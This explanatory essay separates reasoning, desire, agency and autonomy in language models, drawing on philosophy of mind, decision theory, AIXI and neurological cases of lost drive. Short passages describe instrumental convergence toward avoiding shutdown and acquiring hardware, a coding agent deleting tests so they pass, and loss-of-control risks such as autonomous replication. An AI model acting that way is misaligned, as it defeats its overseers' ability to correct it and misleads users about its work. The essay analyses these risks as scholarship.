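# Reasoning Without Desire or Agency in Language Models, and What It Means for Judging Risk

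## Reasoning, desire, agency and autonomy as different properties

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Language models are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and of programs that write software or operate a web browser with little supervision. Reasoning, desire, agency and autonomy are different properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. A common view fails to separate several of these properties. It holds that language models reason but want nothing, and that they lack what an independent being needs, such as lasting memory and plans of its own. Some people go further and conclude that AI is dangerous only in the hands of dangerous users.

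### From predicted text to actions

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths, and training adjusts those strengths to improve the network's outputs. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes P(next token | all earlier tokens), the probability of each token that could come next. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". Software appends a likely token, feeds the longer sequence back into the network, and repeats the process.

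Training has two stages. Pretraining on trillions of words yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on sample conversations and applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, whether the answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits much recent progress to post-training and to models that write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

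The objective used to train a network does not fully describe what the network does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a network trained on next-token prediction can do nothing else. Post-training also optimises the network for other objectives.

A model on its own only outputs text. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of available commands. The model outputs text that names a command, perhaps one that opens a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the job as finished. The same model can therefore be part of a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

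### What the words mean

Reasoning is combining pieces of information in steps to reach a conclusion, whether or not anyone acts on it. Millière and Buckner describe a range of definitions, the strictest of which requires a reasoner to take its premises to justify its conclusion, while the loosest requires only that general procedures drive the steps, rather than memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. By the loosest definition, a pocket calculator reasons in a very thin sense when it does long division, but it has no goal. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that describing a calculator as aiming at correct answers doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

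A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, regardless of who set it. A satnav has a goal in this sense, since after a missed turn it computes a new route to the same address. But it doesn't have a desire, meaning a lasting state of the system itself that disposes it to bring about an outcome. The address comes from the driver and lasts only until the driver enters another.

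Agency is the capacity to act on an environment in pursuit of goals, and it comes in degrees. A football fan watching on television has a strong desire for their team to win but no agency over the match. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. An apprentice electrician who has a full toolbox but asks before cutting each wire has plenty of agency but little autonomy.

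Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it or when it tries. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs every morning in an empty house is autonomous, but its capability is limited because it can't climb stairs. Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody has told it exactly what to do. A locksmith has the capability to open the neighbours' doors but may have no propensity to do it.

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent which keeps failing to reach a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal, so the researchers test basic abilities first. Capability and propensity are both properties of the system itself, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call "intrinsic" factors in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic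 General-Purpose AI*. The "extrinsic" factors are the system's permissions, the setting in which people deploy it, and its affordances, meaning the actions it can take through, for example, tools or network access.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), "agent" and "autonomy" are almost interchangeable, because autonomy is the only part of agency that the experiments vary. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) defines agency more narrowly, as autonomy plus intentionality, goal-directedness and adaptive behaviour. By that definition, a program that carries out assigned tasks unaided has no agency, but it may still be able to delete a database.

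### Why agency and autonomy need separate scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish agency from autonomy because developers can adjust them separately, reducing agency by removing tools and autonomy by requiring the agent to ask its user for feedback. In their first example, an agent runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but its only tool is a calculator, so it has low agency and high autonomy. In their second, an agent has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

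They then define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, the tools and the user's request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries or completes code, and takes no action without the user's say-so.
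2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does most of the work and asks the user which literature to explore. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent for a consequential step.
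5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read its log and press an emergency off-switch.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied this scale to 30 products on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Some products spanned several levels, such as ChatGPT Agent, which ranged from level 2 to level 4 in one interface. On business platforms, a person was often closely involved in setting up an agent, but afterwards a new email could start it with nobody involved. Several command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before editing files or executing commands. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition, so a level 5 rating is not evidence of desire.

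Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in measurement than in theory. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent alone, then adding human help in stages until it passes a success threshold. They would then assign its autonomy level based on the help it needed. A less capable agent will need more help and so score as less autonomous, even if its developer built it never to ask for help. They also concede that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one easy approval to produce the same result.

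### A profile of agency

Autonomy levels describe the user's role and say little about the agent. Dung offers a fuller description, in which a system has a position on each of five dimensions and no single score:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system aims for certain states across many situations and returns to them after a disturbance. The minimal test is whether attributing goals to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A higher form requires it to represent how valuable different outcomes are and to choose actions accordingly.
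- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own behaviour. A high score also requires that it rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. This is a different property from the one that Feng and colleagues measure.
- **Direct impact on the world**, which Dung calls efficacy. The system's behaviour changes things without a person in between.
- **Long-term planning.** The system takes steps that pay off only later, and it has learned to do so.
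- **Acting for reasons**, which Dung calls intentionality. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or reject them, is sufficient. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

Dung gives some of the entries below, including those for the chess engine's goals and the chatbot's lack of autonomy and direct impact. The others come from applying the same criteria to typical products.

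| Dimension | Chess engine | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Clear: its moves make sense as attempts to win | Minimal: accurate text prediction, then answers that score well | Clear: it continues towards the requested result after errors |
| Autonomy | Low: it needs someone to start a game | None: it is inactive until a prompt arrives | Partial: it needs a request, then runs for many steps |
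| Direct impact | Low: it changes only a virtual board | None: a person has to act on the text | Considerable within a computer: it edits files and runs commands |
| Long-term planning | Strong inside the game, if learned | Weak across conversations if it carries nothing over | Moderate or better: it breaks a request into sub-tasks |
| Acting for reasons | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung counts a system as planning only if it has learned to be sensitive to the value of intermediate steps. A chess engine that searches many moves ahead using only hand-written rules would therefore not count as planning.

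Dung treats goal-directedness as necessary for agency, so a robot that moves at random is not an agent, even if it starts itself and knocks things over unaided. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, and none of the five presupposes consciousness. Very simple systems can still be agents of some kind. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a similar profile of seven capacities and call both a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind.

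Drawing on Dung's account, Millière and Buckner compare language models to passive tools. The comparison fits the chatbot column much better than the coding agent column. But both columns could describe the same underlying model, because a scaffold with parts such as stored memory can supply direct impact and much of the planning and independent operation. A scaffold contributes least to the last row, acting for reasons, which is the row closest to the question of desire. So a scaffold can make a product much more of an agent without helping to settle whether it wants anything.

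### Four claims in one

With the terms separated, the popular view turns out to contain four claims:

1. Reasoning without desire is possible in principle.
2. Current language models are a case of it.
3. Reasoning and desire will stay apart as models improve.
4. People should therefore judge the risks of AI differently, and worry less about the systems themselves.

A system can reason without having desires, have desires without agency, and have agency without autonomy. A pocket calculator reasons without desire, on the loose definition of reasoning, but that doesn't settle whether language models have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents can have both beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. On one such account, a desire is whatever plays the role that everyday psychology gives desires, and the sentences that some agents store as their goals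 are meant to play that role. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that training on human feedback makes a model behave as if it had preferences but creates nothing like a desire or a purpose.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, takes a position between them. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their effects several steps later. To have desires, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. On this account, most language agents lack desires because designers specify their goals. The disagreement is largely about whether a desire must have been acquired in the right way or only has to play the right role in the system, and whether a goal can be a system's own depends on the same question.

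Even if current models reason without desire, their successors might not. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence and agency develop together, because acting on the world produces the feedback that corrects a system's picture of it. They point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and got better as its developers removed human input. They add that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents, but that the concept of agency does not require this. If they are right, developers who want better reasoners will have a motive to build systems with more agency. However, their argument does not show that desire develops too, because AlphaZero's developers gave it the goal of winning and it learned only how to achieve that goal.

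Even if reasoning never gives language models desires, they could still be dangerous, because people can use them to pursue their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks, separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control. Some of the same abilities matter to both malicious use and loss of control. Uuk and colleagues name persuasion and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help.

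Harm can occur even if nobody wants it. A coding agent with the goal of making every test pass could delete the tests without having any desire of its own. The agent's access matters a great deal in such a case. Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

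## Whether reasoning requires wanting anything

A pocket calculator is an easy case of reasoning without desire. It is less obvious that a system could reason as widely as a person and still want nothing. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about the closely related question of whether reasoning alone can ever move anyone to act.

### Hume's view and its modern defence

David Hume thought that reason alone can't move anyone to act. "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions," he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and he counted desires among the passions. A walker can work out that there is a spring behind the hill without being thirsty, but it takes thirst to get the walker moving.

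The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory of motivation has two parts. The first is that nobody acts without a desire, and that a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it is enough for action. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is already among its premises. For example, a walker who wants water and works out that the nearest source is a spring up the hill can come to want to climb the hill. If Sinhababu is right, a reasoner with no desires can't acquire one by reasoning.

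Humeans often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their "direction of fit", which the reference entry *Direction of Fit* describes as mind-to-world for beliefs and world-to-mind for desires. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the basket doesn't match their lists, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but the detective should correct his list. A belief is like the detective's list, and a desire is like the shopper's.

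In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) uses this distinction to argue for Hume's view that nobody is motivated without a desire. His reasoning is that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is just what desiring is.

The argument fails if a single state can be both a belief and a desire, such as a conviction about right and wrong that moves a person by itself. Smith considers such a state incoherent, because contrary evidence should remove a belief but leave a desire in place. An objection in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare is that the two halves of the state would be about different things. The belief that racism is wrong brings a desire for less racism, not a desire for racism to stop being wrong, and there is no contradiction in having that belief and that desire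 together. Smith's remaining argument is an appeal to simplicity, that we can explain action without assuming these hybrid states exist.

So some beliefs may still motivate on their own, but the candidates are beliefs about what is good or what one ought to do, not conclusions about whether it rained last night. The Humean theory doesn't settle whether reasoning requires desire either, because it is a theory of what action requires, and reasoning might be a kind of action.

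### Having any goal and having none

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the separation of intellect and motive to artificial agents. Its orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

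The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it would be easy to give a machine a particular goal.

Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom also doesn't need to deny that some goals are irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That preference may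 well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a system could be intelligent without having a final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, on which every point is an agent that has some of both. No point on this graph, including the zero of the goal axis, represents a system with no final goal.

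The difference matters because of instrumental convergence, the other thesis in Bostrom's paper. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist, so the sand-counter has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. This reason for self-preservation depends on having a final goal, so it doesn't apply to a system without one.

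A system can plan for a goal without having that goal, just as a travel agent can find a customer the cheapest way to Lisbon without wanting to go there. So the fact that every plan is for something doesn't rule out a system that has no goals and is still intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

### Prediction, value and choice

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes the same separation precise. A predictor, in this setting, supplies P(outcome | action), the probability of each outcome given each action. That is a description of what would happen. To get a choice, one has to add a utility U(outcome), a number for how good each outcome is. The value of an action is then

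value(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the decision rule is to take the action with the highest value.

Suppose a traveller has two routes to a meeting. Route A gets there on time with probability 0.9 and costs 10. Route B gets there on time with probability 0.6 and costs 2. The utility of an outcome is the value the traveller places on arriving on time, if they do, minus the cost of the route.

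| | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuality is worth 100 | 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 | 0.6 × 100 − 2 = 58 | A |
| Punctuality is worth 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10 | B |

The choice flips when punctuality is worth about 27, because the extra 0.3 chance of being on time is then worth about 8, the same as the extra cost. A traveller who hoped to miss the meeting and valued punctuality at −100 would take route B, which scores −62, over route A, which scores −100. All these travellers can use the same predictor because they agree about the facts and differ only in what they want.

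Without a value, the predictor has no basis for preferring one route to the other. It could list them by the chance of arriving on time, but it could equally well list them by length or number of traffic lights, and none of these lists is a preference. Even the word "cost" assumes a value, since spending 10 is bad only for somebody who wants to keep it. If every outcome has the same utility, every action gets the same score, so the decision rule cannot favor one action over another.

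A system without preferences can still give advice, because the person asking supplies the utilities. "If punctuality is worth 100 to you, take route A" is a statement of fact that anyone who can do the arithmetic can make.

The most general design for an intelligent agent yet written down also keeps reasoning separate from wanting. Its predictive part is a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Given a sequence of data, the method considers every computer program whose output starts with that sequence and gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit of length halves the weight. It then predicts whatever comes next in the programs with the most total weight. The method favours simple explanations that fit the data, and it involves no actions or rewards.

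Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action a and gets back an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In cycle k, with m as the last cycle, it picks its action by the rule

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−length(q)).

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" give what it ranges over. The last sum is Solomonoff's predictor with actions added, and it runs over every program q that would produce the observations and rewards, given the actions. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs are the planner, which assumes that AIXI will take the best available action at each later step and averages over what the environment might return. The square bracket adds up future rewards and is the only place where anything counts as good or bad. If we put another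 quantity there, we get an agent with the same beliefs but different behaviour. If we delete the bracket, there is nothing left to maximise, but we can still use the last sum to predict.

AIXI is a proof in theory that the most general kind of prediction can be separate from value, though no computer can run it exactly, because it would have to consider every possible program. A neural network may not keep the two apart, because nobody writes them as separate parts and training adjusts all the connections together. Engineers who want a predictor without goals still have to find a way to build one.

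### Whether inference is something an agent does

In these formulas, prediction is a calculation that simply runs. Some philosophers deny that reasoning is like this. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be an inference, the first thought must do more than cause the second. A habitually depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the person hasn't inferred the suffering from the fun.

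According to Boghossian, reasoning also requires that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. On this view, reasoning is something a person does with the aim of finding out what follows from their beliefs. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who brings in desire explicitly. Pettit describes a robot that has beliefs but can't ask itself whether they are consistent, and so can't examine the connections between them out of a desire to get its beliefs right. He concludes that the robot can't reason.

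Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, adds the argument that we blame people for reasoning badly, but not for the associations that pop into their heads. Boghossian also imagines a creature hard-wired to go straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over three centuries to prove. The creature would go from true premises to a true conclusion without inferring anything.

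In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) agree that inferring seems to be something a person does, but they reject the condition. One of their worries is that it is too demanding for simple reasoners. In an example from Boghossian's own paper, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge, because the friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding. It seems odd to require that the boy also have a view about evidential support. The condition also threatens to create an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. If the boy's belief that his premises support his conclusion is a further premise, he needs another belief, that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on forever. Boghossian himself uses both problems to argue against the idea that taking is an ordinary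 belief.

Other accounts require much less. *Inferential transitions* argues that a system infers when it moves between representations that have the right kind of structure, guided by rules built into its architecture. On this view, following such a rule involves no desire and is itself an implicit way of taking the premises to support the conclusion. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) describes a continuum from bare causal transitions to conscious, verbal inference, with no sharp line between association and reasoning. Even conscious reasoning is less like deliberate action than it may seem. *The activity of reasoning* sets out to answer sceptics who point out that nobody decides in advance which judgement their reasoning will reach.

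If Boghossian and Pettit are nonetheless right, a system without aims doesn't reason in their sense. Someone who says that language models reason but want nothing would then be wrong that they reason, but could still be right that they want nothing. This is a rather small concession in practice. An engineer who needed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could learn a great deal from a machine that printed a correct one step by step, whether or not the machine had regarded each step as supporting the next. The looser definition of reasoning is the one that matters for what such a machine can do.

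### Aims that stay inside thought

A related objection is that reasoning has a built-in goal because belief aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the slogan to Bernard Williams (1973) and distinguishes several ways of understanding it. On a normative reading, a false belief is defective in the way that a slow clock is defective as a clock, even though the clock doesn't want to be right. On a teleological reading, belief does have a purpose, which may be either a conscious goal of the believer or, as *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* puts it, a "sub-agential" one, which belongs to some process within the believer. Biological functions are similar, since the heart has the function of pumping blood but we don't infer that it wants to. Belief requires something like a desire only if every believer must have truth as a personal goal.

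People reason about things they don't believe. A barrister can work out what would follow from the other side's story while being certain it is false.

A harder problem is how a reasoner decides what to think about next. From "it rained last night" one can validly infer "it rained last night or the moon is made of cheese", and infinitely many other useless things, so something has to select the conclusions worth drawing. In the careful reasoning that Boghossian describes, the thinker starts with a question, such as what follows from a belief or whether a result is plausible. In quick cases like the wet streets, the conclusion comes without any such question.

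Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out around 1990 how an ideal agent would make this selection. A calculation is worth doing if it is likely to improve the agent's eventual choice by more than the agent loses by taking the time to do it. For the traveller who values punctuality at 100, route A leads by 22. Checking whether route B costs 2 or 3 couldn't change the decision, so it isn't worth even a second. On their account, we can't say which calculations are worth doing until we know what the agent values.

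But a reasoner can also choose its next step without relying on values of its own. It can work through the possibilities in a fixed order, as an idealised Solomonoff predictor would, though this is far too slow for most problems. It can use search habits that worked on past problems, or take a question from someone else and look only for what bears on the answer. Someone's values may well have shaped those habits, and someone's values lie behind the question, but the reasoner needn't share them.

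A defender of separation can also grant that reasoning involves aims but argue that these aims are confined to thought. Someone solving a chess problem is looking for a checkmate in three moves, and they can succeed without anyone playing the moves or anything else changing outside the problem. Such an aim isn't a desire about the world, and it gives the reasoner no obvious motive to interfere with anything.

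This is a good reply for a single question with a definite answer, but it gets weaker as the aim becomes more open-ended. One of Bostrom's examples of a possible final goal is calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. The subject is abstract, but there is always another digit, so a machine that cared about reaching it would have a reason to keep running and to acquire more hardware. An abstract subject therefore doesn't make an aim safe. It matters more whether producing the answer completes the aim, and whether the system can act on the world.

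Unlike questions about pi, most interesting questions can't be answered by thought alone. To find out whether a drug works, somebody has to give it to patients, so a reasoner that wanted the truth about the drug would want a trial. Even a system that aims only to make accurate predictions could meet that aim by changing the world to fit its predictions, instead of changing its predictions to fit the world. The aim would then have a desire's direction of fit, though it looked purely intellectual. Some people argue, about the training of AI systems, that long and difficult tasks require sustained aims. If they are right, it is even harder to confine those aims to thought.

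### People who reason but start almost nothing

The case for separation has so far been about what is conceivable, but neurology also offers some evidence from actual minds. People with auto-activation deficit start almost nothing on their own, but many can act and reason when prompted. The condition, also called loss of psychic self-activation or athymhormia, usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep below the cortex.

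Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several very small strokes, he lost interest in his work, his garden and good food. He ate "by principle" and could still do some of his teaching by routine. In the neurologist's office, he would sit silent and motionless until someone asked him a question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When asked what had been on his mind in the meantime, he said that he was "just thinking of nothing". For more than seven years, he never started a conversation with his neurologist and never seemed bored, anxious or depressed. His memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high.

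A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. Habib also retells the case of a 19-year-old woman, one of a group of patients with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a bench in a village square in Corsica one morning for a short rest and found her in exactly the same place after sunset.

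The syndrome isn't always this severe. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had a normal IQ after his strokes but lost his job and couldn't summon the energy to claim unemployment benefit. In one task, a light went from red to amber to green, and he earned more money the sooner he looked at a target after it turned green. It takes about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so to earn the most he had to gamble on when green would come, at the risk of a small fine. Healthy volunteers gambled in 42% of trials, and KD in 8%. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, he began to gamble more, reaching 43% in the last hundred trials of the session. A longer course of another dopamine drug made him less apathetic and more sociable. It seems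 that his willingness to make an effort for a reward could rise and fall without a matching change in his ability to understand the task.

Cases in which drive recovers but cognitive abilities don't, or the reverse, are especially useful for judging whether reasoning requires wanting anything. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. At first he didn't speak or start anything unless somebody stimulated him, and when asked he reported complete mental emptiness. Fifteen months later he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns with an average score of 100. By three years his loss of drive had improved by about 75% on the researchers' scale, and he was choosing films and going shopping, but his difficulties with planning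 and mental flexibility had hardly changed. The researchers also cite one earlier patient who had lost drive but not these abilities, and another with the reverse pattern. They conclude that partly separate circuits serve motivation and cognition.

The reasoning of these patients isn't always intact, though. LD scored only 79 on a test of verbal intelligence. The professor did very badly on the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which a person has to discover the rule for sorting a pack of cards from being told whether each attempt is right. After 50 trials he hadn't found the first rule. LD still did poorly on card sorting after much of his drive had come back, which counts against blaming these results on missing drive. That explanation would suggest that a reasoner without wants is poor at deciding what to try next, since the test requires people to keep coming up with new guesses. Damage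 to neighbouring circuits may instead be responsible for both the missing drive and the poor card sorting.

It is also doubtful that the patients lack desires. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease. When told how hard to squeeze a hand grip, the two groups did equally well. When they could win different sums of money by squeezing harder, both groups showed similar changes in skin conductance in response to the money. Skin conductance is a measure of sweating that reflects emotional arousal. The patients with auto-activation deficit therefore appeared to register that more money was better, but only the people with Parkinson's disease adjusted their grip to the amount at stake. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* notes that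 people with a related problem, adynamia, often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, yet can't get started.

The patients' minds are also not permanently blank. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) describes research by Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues in which patients who had no spontaneous thoughts by day still reported dreams when woken from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

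The syndrome is therefore better evidence that people can reason without starting actions themselves than that they can reason without desire. Even the separation between reasoning and self-started action is incomplete, because Habib mentions that prompting doesn't always work. The patients also developed their ability to reason over decades of having ordinary human wants, so their cases don't show whether a mind could acquire that ability without any. And the professor may still have been acting on some motive when he answered a question, since he said that he did things "just because I ought to".

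Any comparison with language models must allow for the difference between losing a drive and being built without one. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) observes that every animal capable of rational planning can also initiate actions, because animals had to find food and escape predators long before any had complex thoughts. Language models developed complex reasoning first. They can analyse a problem in depth without taking any action, and Sekatskaya concludes that planning and initiating action are linked by an accident of evolution, not by necessity. But she attributes the passivity of most public models to developers, who build them to respond to requests. This makes such a model's silence between prompts even weaker evidence about its desires than the professor's silence was about his.

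## Memory, planning and self-started action as parts of autonomy

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) considered what language models would need to act independently in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*. He looked first to the basal ganglia, brain structures whose damage can leave people unable to start things on their own. He listed seven additions that would lead to "artificial general autonomy", which he thought would take more than general intelligence. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023, but it is about GPT-3 and LaMDA, which came before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what language models lacked then.

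### Sejnowski's seven additions, four years on

1. **Goals and motivation.** A language model's output goes back into its input one word at a time. Sejnowski compares this to the loop between the brain's cortex and the basal ganglia, which produces sequences of movements and thoughts. The basal ganglia also take into account the learned value of the next action. He suggested adding reward-based learning to the model's loop, following TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, which mastered backgammon and Go largely by playing against themselves. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but they use it in training, and a finished model usually gets no reward while someone is using it.
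2. **Long-term memory.** Sejnowski calls language models "amnesics", like people who have lost their hippocampus and can't remember new experiences for more than a few minutes. He expected the next generation to have the equivalent of a hippocampus. What most products have gained is stored notes, which do only part of the job.
3. **Continuity in long conversations.** The models of 2022 easily lost the thread. Neurons hold traces of recent activity over many time scales, and Sejnowski proposed building something similar into the networks. Developers mostly solved the problem by letting models take in more text at once, from about two thousand tokens for GPT-3 to a million or more for some later models.
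4. **Senses.** Early models knew about sights and sounds only from written descriptions. Many models now take in images and audio directly.
5. **A body.** Sejnowski thought that building a body as flexible as ours would be even harder than teaching a machine to talk. Engineers have connected language models to robots, but most agents that people use have a computer in place of a body.
6. **Survival without constant help.** Language models depended on a steady supply of curated data and on programmers to improve them. Sejnowski suggested borrowing from the brain systems that keep animals alive in uncertain surroundings. This is still largely missing, because people choose the data, pay for the hardware and decide what to train, even though models now write much of the code.
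7. **A longer childhood.** Human brains mature over many years, with different areas maturing at different times, and Sejnowski thought that AI systems might need something similar to become autonomous and to match people's values. Developers do train models in stages, but learning mostly stops when the model is released to the public.

The list has no separate items for planning or for starting to act without a prompt, though its item on goals partly covers both. Sejnowski pictured language models as components of larger systems of many interacting networks, much as language is one part of what a brain does. Engineers did build larger systems, but mostly from ordinary software.

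### Three places to keep a memory

An AI product can keep information in the text in view, in stored notes or in the model's weights. The text in view is everything the model receives as input, including the conversation so far. Stored notes are files or database entries outside the model, and software adds selected ones to the text in view. The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use.

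| | How long it lasts | Can it carry a goal into a new session? |
|---|---|---|
| Text in view | Until the session ends or the text gets too long | No, unless somebody puts the text back in |
| Stored notes | Until a person or program deletes them | Yes, if the software retrieves the right note |
| Weights | Until the developer trains the model again | Yes, and into every user's sessions, but the goal has to get there through training |

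A language model's stored notes are like a diary for a man who can't form new memories. He can still keep a dentist's appointment if he writes it down and looks in the diary that morning, but if he writes down the wrong day, he has no memory of the appointment to check it against.

A goal can outlast a session as a sentence in a file. If an assistant's notes include "find her a flat for under €900 a month", each new session can start with that goal, even though the network retained nothing from the earlier session when it wrote the note. Anyone with access to the file can read the goal and delete it. A goal in the weights would be much harder to find and would be present even in a session without notes. But the weights are better suited to general tendencies, such as carrying on after an error, than to one person's particular task.

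In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a background process that automatically writes and updates notes. According to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026), ChatGPT's factual recall on OpenAI's own test rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes a business product that gives teams agents with their own files, tools and persistent memory.

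*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from October 2025, gave a much less favorable assessment. It scored models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human cognition, each worth 10 points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, up from 27 for GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 4 for vision and 6 for hearing, where GPT-4 had scored 0. But both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the gist of a story and consistently applying a user's correction without being reminded. A follow-up, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), gives both models zero on every part of this ability and concludes that they have "no durable storage".

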